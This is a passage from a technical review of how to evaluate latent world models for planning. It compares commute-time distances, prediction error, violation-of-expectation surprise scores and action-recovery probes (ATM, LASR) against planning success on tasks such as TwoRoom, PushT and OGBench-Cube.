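where vol(G) is a constant for the whole graph. This has the form of a squared Euclidean distance. An encoder that outputs the numbers u_k(s)/√λ_k would therefore have squared latent distances proportional to commute times, which is just what a distance-minimising planner could use.

Hauri, Buttaroni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning* that such an encoder's variance in direction k has to be proportional to 1/λ_k, so that slowly changing features, such as which room the agent is in, count for more than fast ones. LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term works against this by pushing all the variances towards the same value. The need for unequal variances is also a more principled reason to distrust a high effective rank.

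Their model predicts the change in the latent, penalises large changes, and prevents collapse with a term that rewards a large determinant of the latents' covariance matrix. They prove that the best possible encoder under this loss has the right scaling if the environment is deterministic and reversible. On a small graph, squared latent distances matched the known commute times with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for a standard method that favours equal variances.

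Planning improved most for goals 100 moves away, with 125 moves allowed:

| Task | Random actions | LeWorldModel | Commute-time model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 1% | 17% | 98% |
| PointMaze | 11% | 28% | 99% |
| Reacher | 7% | 81% | 98% |
| OGBench-Cube | 46% | 62% | 73% |
| Scene (a robot arm with several objects) | 24% | 40% | 58% |
| PushT | 0% | 15% | 27% |

For goals 25 moves away, the two models did about equally well on Reacher and PushT, and the commute-time model did better on the other four tasks. This is consistent with distances mattering most when the goal is far away. But Hauri and colleagues also changed the predictor's size, its output and the normalisation, so they can't attribute the whole gain to the distances.

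Commute time exaggerates the distance through a doorway, because a random walk is slow to find the door. A step through a one-cell doorway that is the only link between two rooms has about twice the commute time of a step between neighbouring cells in a large open grid, though a competent agent needs one move for either. The exaggeration is probably harmless in TwoRoom, but commute time and the shortest route are different targets.

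### Outside the maze

Nearly all the encouraging results for the distance test come from navigation. Hu and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on five tasks, using the physical quantities relevant to each. Beside it are their planning success rates with a variant of CEM, averaged over five amounts of search:

| Task | Correlation, LeWorldModel | Correlation, DINO-WM | Success, LeWorldModel | Success, DINO-WM |
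|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 0.41 | 0.85 | 82.5% | 98.2% |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.50 | 80.9% | 90.4% |
| PushT | 0.13 | 0.70 | 63.9% | 51.7% |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.46 | 78.8% | 73.3% |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.00 | 0.46 | 64.3% | 62.5% |

The TwoRoom figure for LeWorldModel agrees closely with Singh's 0.42 for the released model. The test correctly identifies the better planner on TwoRoom, but on PushT, Reacher and the cube task the model with the better distances plans worse, although the gap on the cube task is small. On PushT and Reacher, DINO-WM's predictions are much less accurate, which a test of the encoder alone can't detect.

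Better distances can still help when the rest of the model stays the same. Hu and colleagues added a term to LeWorldModel's training that rewards correlation between latent and true distances. Success rose on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 points. As a control, they used the same labels to train the model to output the physical state, which made the state easy to decode but left the distances about as poor as before. The control helped less than the distance term on four tasks but slightly more on PushT, so distance can't be the only factor on that task.

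They also prove a bound on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best candidate, with one term for poor distances and one for prediction errors. The bound is too loose to predict how well a model plans. With 300 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the distance term alone allows the chosen plan to be 11 standard deviations worse than the best.

Earlier versions of *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (Smolyanskiy and Shock, 2026) claimed that a measure of the latent space's shape could predict when planning with a model would break down. The measure was the share of the reward signal that lies in directions future observations can reveal. In one training run on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, its correlation with planning performance was −0.71. Across more runs the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew the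 claim.

They then screened 27 offline measures, each summarised in four ways, on 17 training runs. None of the 108 results was stronger than chance would produce from so many attempts. The best had a correlation of 0.82 with one measure of planning performance, but on 12 new runs its correlations were −0.17 and −0.09.

Scale was part of the problem, because stretching the latent in one direction changes the share without changing what the model computes. When Smolyanskiy and Shock rescaled the latents to equal variance, the correlation changed sign in all eight runs of a second task. This objection is weaker against the distance test. A planner that minimises latent distance will choose different plans if the latent is stretched, so the score should change too. In LunarLander, the planner maximises predicted reward, so stretching the latent doesn't change its plans.

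The lesson about sample size still applies here. Smolyanskiy and Shock's first claim was based on 100 checkpoints from a single training run, and Singh's ordering is based on only four checkpoints. Anyone who wants to choose models by latent distance should first check that the distance agrees with a few real planning tests, using several training runs on the same task.

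## Can a model's own prediction error serve as the test?

Prediction error can expose a badly trained predictor, but it is a poor way to choose between reasonably good models, because lower error often doesn't lead to better planning. Researchers also check whether the error jumps when something impossible happens. This works for crude violations, such as an object teleporting, but is much less reliable for subtle ones.

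### Scoring a model with its own loss

The simplest possible test is to measure a model's prediction error on recordings it hasn't seen. The tester needs no labels, probe or planner. Over N logged transitions, the one-step error is

(1/N) Σ ‖F(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

where z_{t+1} comes from the picture that actually followed. The predictor starts from a real latent every time, so its errors can't accumulate. The multi-step form is ‖ẑ_{t+H} − z_{t+H}‖², the error at the end of a rollout of H steps under the recorded actions. This is closer to planning, although a planner also tries actions that appear in no recording.

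Neither number is very useful for comparing models. If an encoder multiplied all its latents by 10 and the predictor adjusted to match, the error would rise 100-fold, but a planner that minimises latent distance would choose the same plans.

Collapse is the extreme case of low prediction error alongside poor planning. *No Gaussian Required* (Boylan and Hokamp, 2026) trained LeWorldModel on TwoRoom without its anti-collapse term. The prediction loss fell almost to zero, but planning success was 28%, compared with 85.5% for the normal model. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the term cut the error five steps ahead by four orders of magnitude and made planning worse on all four usual tasks.

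### What normalisation repairs

As described earlier, latent rollout consistency (LRC), from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, corrects for scale by using R². The formula averages R² over the latent's coordinates, weighted by variance, which simplifies to

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ_e ‖z_{e,H} − ẑ_{e,H}‖² / Σ_e ‖z_{e,H} − z̄_H‖²

The sums run over episodes e, and z̄_H is the average latent at step H. Multiplying every latent by 10 no longer changes the value of the fraction, because the top and bottom both grow by a factor of 100.

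This corrects the scale, but it can't show whether the latent contains anything useful. A PushT encoder that encoded the dot's position but nothing about the block could score close to 1, since the dot is easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore recommend using LRC with a probe.

Cheung and He apply their decoder, which expresses errors in physical units, to both the real next latent and the predicted one. The difference between the two errors is the predictor's contribution. On OGBench-Cube this was 0.3% of the total, so the decoded error there is nearly useless for judging the predictor. The method also needs labels, which removes much of the appeal of using prediction error.

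### Accurate rollouts and poor control

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compared LRC with reward for DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. Some of their results on CartPole show how far apart the two can be:

| Model | Input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One picture and the true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
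| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | One picture and the true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With pictures as input, TD-MPC2 lost nearly all its accuracy at 30 steps but almost none of its reward, while LeWorldModel stayed accurate but lost most of its reward. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy and a value function from reward, which may make up for bad rollouts. LeWorldModel has only its planner, and swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps.

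The paper concludes that none of the models it studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This conclusion seems too strong for models given the true state, since LeWorldModel had near-perfect rollouts and a high reward in that case. It fits the models trained on pixels much better.

LRC can also underrate a model that plans well. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner perfect dynamics and added noise to the encoder, LRC fell sharply while the reward could stay high. The initial error grows over a long rollout, but the planner takes a new observation after every action. In their experiment with noisy dynamics, described earlier, LRC fell along with the reward. So LRC is most informative for comparing models that differ mainly in their predictors.

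### Objective mismatch

This problem is older than latent world models. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named it "objective mismatch". The model is trained to predict one step ahead accurately but is used for control, and improving one doesn't necessarily improve the other.

One study compared 1,000 models of CartPole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. Models that assigned a higher likelihood to an expert's recordings tended to yield more reward. Likelihood on data covering the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward. A tester should therefore measure error in the kinds of situation the agent will meet.

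Lambert and colleagues also took a CartPole model that achieved a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The changes they found cut the reward to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. This proves that an accurate model doesn't guarantee good control, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because nobody normally searches for the most harmful model of a given accuracy.

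The reverse is also possible. A model can be inaccurate and still support perfect planning, as Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue. Many planning methods repeatedly apply the Bellman update, which revises an estimate v of how good each state is:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Here the policy π chooses the action a, the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′, and γ discounts future rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and functions v if they produce the same updates for all of them. Suppose clouds drift behind a robot's table and no function in the set depends on them. A model that predicts the clouds at random can still produce the same updates as the real environment, however large its prediction error. Grimm and colleagues conclude that a model with limited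 capacity should use it for what planning requires.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the proposed remedies. Latent models may still have the problem. An encoder can drop the clouds, but LeWorldModel trains without any reward, so nothing in its loss identifies what a later task will need. In TwoRoom, the dot's position accounted for less than 1% of the planner's cost, and irrelevant directions could easily dominate the prediction error just as much.

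### What happens when the error falls

Cheung and He tested this on LeWorldModel by training the released PushT model for five more epochs, and they did this three times. The last column covers episodes in which the block starts in a position that is rare in the training data.

| Extra epochs | Change in decoded error | Planning success | Success from rare positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 90.0% | 80.0% |
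| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch improved both prediction error and planning success. After that, the error kept falling but planning success stayed flat. Across the 15 checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between the two was −0.010. Success from rare positions also stayed flat despite having plenty of room to rise, so the lack of improvement was not because the task was too easy.

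The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence against prediction error than it appears, because average success varied by only about one point after the first epoch, too little for tests of 50 episodes to resolve. Including the starting model changes the correlation to −0.88, but that figure depends entirely on the first epoch. Prediction error seems to have separated a weaker checkpoint from better ones without helping to rank the better ones.

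The benefit of lower error also varies between tasks. In TwoRoom, five more epochs of training cut the error by 93%, but success changed by only −0.7 points. In PushT, error fell by 40% and success rose by 4.9 points, the only one of these changes in success that was clearly different from zero. A limit elsewhere in the system would explain the TwoRoom result. Singh's most accurate TwoRoom model also planned badly towards distant goals until a better cost function replaced latent distance.

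In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) removed the effect of the search by having each model choose from the same fixed set of plans. They continued training in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7. The error fell by 23% both for DINO-WM on PushT and for LeWorldModel on the cube task, but DINO-WM's choices closed half the gap to those it would have made with perfect predictions, while LeWorldModel's didn't improve.

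The likely reason is that much of the error is the same for every plan. Suppose two plans really end 6 and 6.5 units from the goal, along a line:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Mean squared error | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distance | 6 | 6.5 | | A |
| First model's prediction | 8 | 8.5 | 4 | A |
| Second model's prediction | 6.4 | 6.2 | 0.125 | B |

The first model has 32 times the error and makes the right choice, because it is wrong by the same amount about both plans. Min and colleagues split the error for K plans from one starting state in just this way:

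(1/K) Σ ‖ẑ_k − z_k‖² = ‖mean(ẑ) − mean(z)‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(ẑ_k − mean(ẑ)) − (z_k − mean(z))‖²

The first term is the error that all the plans share, and the second is the error in how the plans differ. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, the shared error was larger. They then corrected each part in turn, using the true outcomes. In six of those 14 cases, correcting only the smaller part led to better choices, even though it left more total error. (A shared error isn't always harmless. It acts like a shift in the goal, so it can change the choice when the plans end close to the goal.)

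A fall in total prediction error is still some evidence that planning has improved. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, the size of the fall had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with the improvement in the chosen plans, and the correlation was 0.82 for the part of the error that can change how plans are ranked. But measuring that part requires executing many plans from the same state, which can't be done with a log alone.

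### Does the error rise when something impossible happens?

Psychologists use a method called violation of expectation to study infants, who can't describe what they expect. Infants see two closely matched scenes, one of which is impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. If they look longer at the impossible scene, this suggests they expected something else.

For world models, researchers use prediction error in place of looking time and call it surprise. They check when the error rises, rather than how low it is. They compare each model's errors only with its own, so its latent scale doesn't matter. A fully collapsed model fails because its error is the same for both scenes.

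Maes and colleagues measured LeWorldModel's prediction error in TwoRoom, PushT and OGBench-Cube. Partway through a recording, they either changed an object's colour or moved objects to random places. Moving objects raised the error significantly in all three environments (p < 0.01). Changing the colour had a weaker effect that was not significant. They take this as evidence that the model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones.

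Boylan and Hokamp measured how much prediction error rises when a transition is corrupted. They replaced either the action or the next latent with one from another clip, then divided the error on the corrupted transition by the error on the real one. They compared LeWorldModel with AC-MTM, their variant of it, which prevents collapse by training the latents so that the agent's action can be inferred from them.

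| Task | Model | Swapped action | Jump to another state | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | LeWorldModel | 152× | 1,246× | 93.2% |
| PushT | AC-MTM | 10× | 40× | 86.7% |
| OGBench-Cube | LeWorldModel | 274× | 835× | 66.2% |
| OGBench-Cube | AC-MTM | 82× | 434× | 78.8% |

The error rose on at least 99.95% of clips in every row. Boylan and Hokamp warn against comparing the ratios between models, because a model with a tiny normal error can have a very large ratio without modeling the environment any better. The cube results support this, since LeWorldModel has the higher ratios there but plans worse. The share of clips on which the error rises doesn't help in choosing a model either, because it is close to 100% for both.

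*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result on subtler violations. The paper tests V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, which learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos and takes no actions as input. The test shows the model a possible and an impossible video and counts the one with the higher prediction error as impossible. Guessing would score 50% on each of the three benchmarks. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

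Garrido and colleagues ran untrained networks as a control, because some benchmarks contain superficial clues. On IntPhys videos about whether objects continue to exist when hidden, a smaller V-JEPA model averaged 86%, compared with 51% for untrained networks. But the V-JEPA model did not significantly outperform untrained networks on GRASP's tests of solidity, collisions and constant colour, or on InfLevel's tests of solidity and gravity. The scores are somewhat inflated, because Garrido and colleagues picked the number of context frames that worked best for each model and property.

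### The case against surprise

A high error may simply mean that a video is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, designed an experiment to separate the two explanations. They rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, and gave each scene two endings. The last column shows the average error of a large V-JEPA 2 model:

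| Scene | Ending | Possible? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | The sphere stops | Yes | Higher |
| Solid platform | The sphere falls through | No | Lower |
| Gap | The sphere stops in mid-air | No | Higher |
| Gap | The sphere falls through | Yes | Lower |

The model's error was higher whenever the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. A tester who used only the gap would have concluded that the model had learned about support, while one who used only the platform would have concluded that it had learned the opposite of correct physics.

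Both endings of a scene share the same opening frames, so the model makes one prediction, and comparing the errors shows which ending is closer to it. The results are consistent with a model that ignored the platform and predicted the sphere would keep falling. They also fit the earlier V-JEPA results better than they first appear to, because falling through a platform violates solidity, one of the properties on which V-JEPA showed no significant gain.

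The problem gets worse without a matched pair, because someone monitoring a robot sees only one video at a time and has to decide how much error is too much. Hristov and colleagues set an error threshold on separate scenes and applied it to 256 new configurations. It was right 53.9% of the time, weighting possible and impossible clips equally. It flagged about 69% of the possible clips as impossible, including every clip in which the sphere came to rest on the solid platform.

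Appearance affects the error too. Hristov and colleagues tested a smaller V-JEPA 2 model on videos of objects interacting. Its average error rose when they replaced the video with a single repeated frame and fell when they shifted the colours throughout a clip. The encoder in this test had access to the frames the model was supposed to predict, so these results are harder to interpret than those of the sphere experiment.

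They found a similar sensitivity in models that take actions. On PushT, they compared supplying the opposite action with changing a colour, matching the two for how much they altered the picture. The wrong action raised the error in LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, so all three use the action. But in one comparison, the colour change raised the error 16 times as much as the wrong action for DINO-WM, and 6 times as much for JEPA-WM. LeWorldModel's error also rose more with the colour change than with the wrong action in the comparisons with larger visible changes. The non-significant colour result in Maes and colleagues' test is therefore weak evidence that LeWorldModel ignores appearance.

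Sensitivity to colour isn't always a fault. Objects don't normally change colour by themselves, as Hristov and colleagues acknowledge, so an abrupt change is arguably a violation too. In PushT, colour also helps distinguish the dot from the block.

The sphere experiment covers one model and one family of simple scenes, and the platform and gap also differ in their shadows and in what they hide from view. It therefore can't establish how often surprise fails, but it does show that a tester needs to check impossible events in several contexts and measure false alarms before using a threshold.

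### Measuring surprise where the violation is

Most surprise scores average the error over the whole picture, so a change in the background can outweigh the event itself. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, address this by measuring the error only where the violation is visible. They compare the outlines of the relevant object in the possible and impossible videos. The first frame in which the outlines differ marks the start of the violation, and the patches of the picture where they differ mark its location. The score is

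S = E_impossible − E_possible

with both errors averaged over those patches alone. A positive score counts as correct.

Xu and Cai applied the global and local scores to 150 pairs of videos, using a small V-JEPA model that they had trained on footage from cameras worn by young children:

| | Local score correct | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score correct | 47 | 19 |
| Global score wrong | 24 | 60 |

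The two scores disagreed on 43 pairs, or 28.7%. In 19 of these, the global score was right but the local score, which measures error at the violation, was wrong, so the global score's success probably had little to do with the physics being tested. But the local score was right on only 47% of all pairs and the global score on 44%, both below chance, so this checkpoint could not detect violations even when the error was measured in the right place.

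Results for other models were mixed. On videos that test whether objects move along continuous paths, switching from the global to the local score lowered accuracy from about 80% to 54% for a model trained on similar footage, but raised it from about 68% to 73% for a much larger V-JEPA model. The drop suggests that the first model's higher accuracy with the global score came partly from errors elsewhere in the picture.

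Agreement between the scores is not a sign of understanding either. It was about 89% before training, fell to 59% partway through, and returned to 89% by the end, when accuracy was still close to chance.

Local scoring removes errors from the background, but it wouldn't necessarily fix the sphere experiment, where the model's prediction may be wrong about the sphere itself. Xu and Cai found such a case, where the error at the violation was higher for the possible video than for the impossible one. They suggest the possible video may have been harder to predict because its object was moving. Local scoring also requires matched videos and object outlines. A simulator can supply both, but for real footage someone has to stage the events and mark the objects.

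## Can actions be recovered from the changes they cause in the latent space?

A probe can usually recover actions, at least in part, from the changes they cause in the latent space. On OGBench-Cube, how easily it does so correlates with planning success much more strongly than prediction error does. The evidence for other tasks is weaker, and recovery error can also be low because the recorded agent's actions were easy to guess.

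### Why actions need to leave a trace

A planner scores a plan using only the latents that the predictor returns. If pushing the T from the left led to almost the same predicted latent as pushing it from the right, both plans would get almost the same score, and the planner would have no good basis for choosing between them.

Inverse dynamics, which means inferring an action from the states before and after it, offers a way to check for this. If a probe can work out which action came between two latents, different actions must have left different traces. (A related measure, empowerment, asks how far an agent's actions can spread its possible futures apart.)

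In *Delta-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 512 starting points in TwoRoom, changed only the last action, and recorded how far each action moved the predicted latent compared with no action. LeWorldModel's average responses to different actions largely overlapped, while those of their own model, Delta-JEPA, were clearly separate. LeWorldModel still reached 75% of the goals in their planning tests, compared with 100% for Delta-JEPA. The comparison of responses used averages in a two-dimensional projection, which may have hidden some of LeWorldModel's response.

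### Inverse risk

Chen's test, the Action-Consistency Transfer Matrix (ATM), puts a number on how much the traces leave uncertain. Let A be the recorded action, and let Ξ be what a transition contains: the latent before, the latent after and the difference between them. The inverse risk is

R* = E[tr Var(A | Ξ)]

Var(A | Ξ) is the covariance matrix of the actions that could have produced a given transition. The trace, tr, sums the variances of the action's coordinates, and E averages over transitions. The inverse risk is 0 if every transition identifies its action exactly.

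A tester can't observe R*, but can fit a probe h and measure its error:

E‖A − h(Ξ)‖² = R* + E‖h*(Ξ) − h(Ξ)‖²

Here h* is the best possible guess, the average action given that transition. The last term is never negative, so an imperfect probe makes the action look harder to recover than it is.

Inverse risk can be high even when the model's latents are perfect. Suppose an action is a block of five independent moves along a line, each with a variance of 1, with no obstacles. The images before and after the block show only the net displacement. The best guess for each move is a fifth of that displacement, which leaves a variance of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 per move.

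In TwoRoom, Chen measured errors of 0.79 to 0.80 for models that reached at least 87% of their goals. These errors may match the example partly by luck, since recorded moves are rarely independent. But the example plausibly explains why the error is so high on such an easy task, and why Chen compares scores only within a task.

### The four errors

ATM takes four steps:

1. Encode the pictures before and after each logged action, and form the real transition [z_t, z_{t+1}, z_{t+1} − z_t].
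2. Run the predictor on z_t and the same action, and form the predicted transition [z_t, ẑ_{t+1}, ẑ_{t+1} − z_t].
3. Train one small two-layer network to recover the action from real transitions, and another to recover it from predicted ones.
4. Test both networks on both kinds of transition, and record the mean squared errors.

| | Tested on real transitions | Tested on predicted transitions |
|---|---|---|
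| Trained on real transitions | D_TT | D_TP |
| Trained on predicted transitions | D_PT | D_PP |

(The T stands for "true".) D_TT depends only on the encoder. The predictor enters through the other three errors, and Chen summarises the first of these as a relative gap:

G = (D_TP − D_TT) / D_TT

If the predictor ignored the action, its output would be the same whatever the agent did. D_TP would then be high, and so would D_PP unless the action could be inferred from the starting latent. *FICReg* uses the same check during training. It trains an inverse model on real transitions, then freezes it and uses it to evaluate the predictor's output.

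A low D_PP with a high D_PT points to a different fault. A probe trained on predictions can read actions from predictions but fails on real transitions. This can happen because the predictor receives the action as an input. For example, if real pictures never use one coordinate of the latent, the predictor could copy the action into it. The probe would then read the action perfectly from predictions but fail on real transitions, where that coordinate holds no information about the action. The copied action could also mislead a planner, which compares predicted latents with a goal that came from a real picture.

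### Ranking models on OGBench-Cube

Chen compared these errors with planning success on OGBench-Cube, where success rates vary more than on PushT or TwoRoom. The signs are set so that a higher score should mean better planning.

| Score | Spearman correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 0.498 |
| Error on real transitions, D_TT | 0.813 |
| D_TT and the gap G | 0.824 |
| D_TT, G and a measure of lopsidedness | 0.809 |

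Nearly all of the signal comes from D_TT. The score that Chen uses for ranking adds a small penalty for the gap:

S = −D_TT − λ|G|

With λ = 0.036, the value fitted to LeWorldModel-style models, two of the cube models get these scores:

- LeWorldModel: −0.3665 − 0.036 × 0.0045 = −0.3667
- LeWorldModel with an added action loss: −0.1587 − 0.036 × 0.0096 = −0.1590

The second model ranks higher and also plans better, with 84% success compared with 74% for the first. But the gap contributes less than 0.3% of either score. In cases like these, S measures almost only the encoder, and the predictor would affect the ranking only if the gap were very large.

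Overall, S put 82.84% of model pairs in the right order, and 98.81% of those whose success differed by more than 5 points. Splitting the pairs into separate bands shows where the mistakes are:

| Difference in success | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 527 | 61% |
| 2 to 5 points | 497 | 79% |
| 5 to 10 points | 718 | 99% |
| More than 10 points | 123 | 100% |

For the closest pairs of models, S does little better than chance, but an ordinary planning test can't reliably separate such models either.

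The high accuracy for larger differences is more impressive, but the evidence is narrower than it looks. About 62 models are enough to make 1,865 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. The models also include variants trained with a loss that directly lowers D_TT. If much of the accuracy comes from telling these apart from ordinary models, the score may be less accurate on models that weren't trained to make actions recoverable. Chen also fitted λ to the same models, though this matters little when D_TT accounts for almost all of the score's accuracy.

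The PushT probes in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* give a partial check. The probe for the recorded action put the four working models in nearly the right order, with one tie, but its scores were so close that noise could easily have changed the order.

### Training models to reveal the action

If recoverable actions help planning, training a model to make them recoverable should improve its success rate. Chen tested this by adding an action-recovery loss to LeWorldModel, applied to real transitions, predicted ones or both, without changing the planner.

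The table also gives lopsidedness, which Chen defines as

|D_TT − D_PP| / mean(D_TT, D_PP) + |G − G′|

where G′ = (D_PT − D_PP) / D_PP is the gap in the other direction. A value near 0 means that the two kinds of transition behave alike.

| Task | Added action loss | D_TT | Gap | Lopsidedness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | None | 0.803 | 1.3% | 0.01 | 87% |
| TwoRoom | Real transitions | 0.796 | 2.5% | 0.01 | 92% |
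| TwoRoom | Predicted transitions | 0.794 | 0.7% | 12.8 | 94% |
| TwoRoom | Both | 0.791 | 6.1% | 73.1 | 92% |
| PushT | None | 0.183 | 3.7% | 0.23 | 96% |
| PushT | Real transitions | 0.162 | 1.2% | 0.09 | 100% |
| PushT | Predicted transitions | 0.173 | 10.6% | 13.6 | 100% |
| PushT | Both | 0.153 | 25.0% | 4.4 | 98% |
| OGBench-Cube | None | 0.367 | 0.5% | 0.01 | 74% |
| OGBench-Cube | Real transitions | 0.159 | 1.0% | 0.08 | 84% |
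| OGBench-Cube | Predicted transitions | 0.338 | 1.6% | 3.0 | 78% |
| OGBench-Cube | Both | 0.154 | 4.6% | 1.3 | 84% |

The cube results fit the theory well. The two models with much lower D_TT are also the two best planners.

Lopsidedness looks far less useful. Every lopsided model in the table planned better than plain LeWorldModel, although Chen interprets lopsidedness as a sign of shortcuts that do more harm on harder tasks. In TwoRoom, the model with the most lopsided matrix had a 92% success rate, the same as the model trained with the action loss on real transitions alone.

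The five-move example may explain why. A loss on predicted transitions can train the predictor to encode each separate move, which brings D_PP close to 0. Real pictures show only the total distance, so D_PT stays high for any model. Because D_PP is the denominator of lopsidedness, lopsidedness can become very large even if the extra detail in the predictions does no harm. A value of 73.1 requires D_PT to be at least 70 times D_PP.

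The gains in success are also uncertain. The success rates for plain LeWorldModel come from Maes and colleagues' published results, and other researchers have measured lower rates with their own setups. If each rate came from 50 episodes, the 10-point gain on the cube task would have a standard error of about 8 points.

Delta-JEPA provides stronger evidence because Zhang and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel themselves and tested every model on 500 episodes with three seeds. Their model replaces LeWorldModel's anti-collapse term with an action-recovery loss. The action decoder receives the latents before and after the action in one version, and only the difference between them in the final version.

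| Task | LeWorldModel | Decoder sees both latents | Decoder sees the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 74.9% | 95.9% | 100.0% |
| Reacher | 79.9% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| PushT | 84.5% | 76.5% | 89.1% |
| OGBench-Cube | 64.1% | 78.6% | 79.3% |

The final version is the best on every task, although only by a small margin on Reacher. On PushT, the version that is given both latents plans worse than LeWorldModel. Boylan and Hokamp's AC-MTM, which also uses action recovery to prevent collapse, has the same pattern of results, improving on the cube task but doing worse on PushT. So recoverable actions seem to help in general, but some ways of encouraging them do not.

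Zhang and colleagues suggest that a decoder given both latents can pick up cues to the action from the second picture alone, even if the latents don't represent the change. Giving the decoder only the difference between the latents makes this harder. ATM's probes receive both latents as well as their difference, so they may pick up the same cues.

Success also depends on what the model has to recover. On Reacher, the success rate fell from 81% to 65% when Delta-JEPA had to recover the movement of the arm's tip instead of the action. Recovering the movement of the joints, which the actions control more directly, worked almost as well as recovering the action.

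Making actions recoverable doesn't necessarily make the state easier to read. On PushT, a linear probe's estimates of the block's position correlated with the true position at 0.93 for Delta-JEPA and 0.98 for LeWorldModel, even though Delta-JEPA planned better.

### Other model families, and the time it takes

ATM's weighting doesn't carry over from one family of models to another. Chen added DINO-WM checkpoints to the cube comparison and first kept λ at 0.036, then refitted it on the mixed group:

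| Pairs | Number | Correct with λ = 0.036 | Correct with λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LeWorldModel-style, one DINO-WM | 604 | 68.54% | 89.90% |
| Both DINO-WM | 40 | 70.00% | 32.50% |
| All pairs | 2,509 | 78.24% | 83.10% |

Such a small change in λ can reorder models only if some of them have very large gaps between real and predicted transitions. These are presumably the DINO-WM checkpoints, which according to Chen tend to have a lower D_TT but a larger gap. The original λ penalised them too heavily for this gap, while the new one gives it almost no weight.

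With the new λ, the score ranks pairs of DINO-WM checkpoints worse than chance. This could be noise, since there are only 40 such pairs and their success rates are similar. But the 89.90% may also be too high, because Chen fitted λ on the same pairs used to test the score. Choosing λ for a new family of models would require planning results for some of them first.

ATM also averages DINO-WM's grid of vectors into one before fitting its probes, which could hide a small change in a few patches.

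ATM takes about 3 to 5 seconds per checkpoint on stored latents, roughly 36 to 60 times faster than a 50-episode planning test of LeWorldModel. This excludes the time to encode the images. Chen claimed a speedup of more than 100 times in the abstract of the paper's first version. In the revised version, Chen describes speed as a practical benefit and no longer as the main contribution.

ATM doesn't need labelled states, but it still trains probes for every model, so it saves no time over an ordinary linear probe.

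### When the action was easy to guess

The choice of recordings can make actions look more recoverable than they are. Suppose the recorded agent always heads for the door when it is in the left-hand room. A probe could then guess the action from the starting latent alone and get a low error, even if the latents contained no trace of the change it caused. None of ATM's four errors measures how much of the action a probe could guess this way. The problem is smaller when every model is tested on the same recordings, because such guessing helps them all similarly.

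Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Gain*, designed a test that subtracts this help. It applies to latent-action models, which watch video without action labels and infer a vector that stands for whatever action took place between frames. Developers can then train robots on ordinary video, provided that the vector really does represent the action. The test is called LASR (latent action support ratio):

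LASR = E_Z / min(E_state, E_control)

Each E is the error of a linear predictor on held-out episodes. All three predict the same target, either the recorded action or the change in the robot's physical state. The first receives the current state and the inferred vector, the second receives only the state, and the third receives the state and something that isn't an action, such as how much of the episode has passed. A ratio below 1 means the vector helps more than either alternative.

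The control changes some results. In one comparison, a model called LAPA had an error of 2.3075 (in units of 10⁻⁴), slightly better than the 2.3113 for the state alone. But the control's error was lower still, at 2.2926, so LASR was 1.0065 and LAPA failed. Across 50 comparisons of this kind, the inferred vector beat the state alone in 20 and lost to the control in 8 of those.

Zhou and colleagues tested five models on recordings of a two-armed robot handling a battery and on five simulated tasks. In the simulation, they took four different actions from exactly the same state, so the action couldn't be inferred from the state. They decoded an action from each model's vector, executed it, and checked which of the four outcomes it matched. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

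| Model | LASR, real robot | LASR, simulation | Correct outcome |
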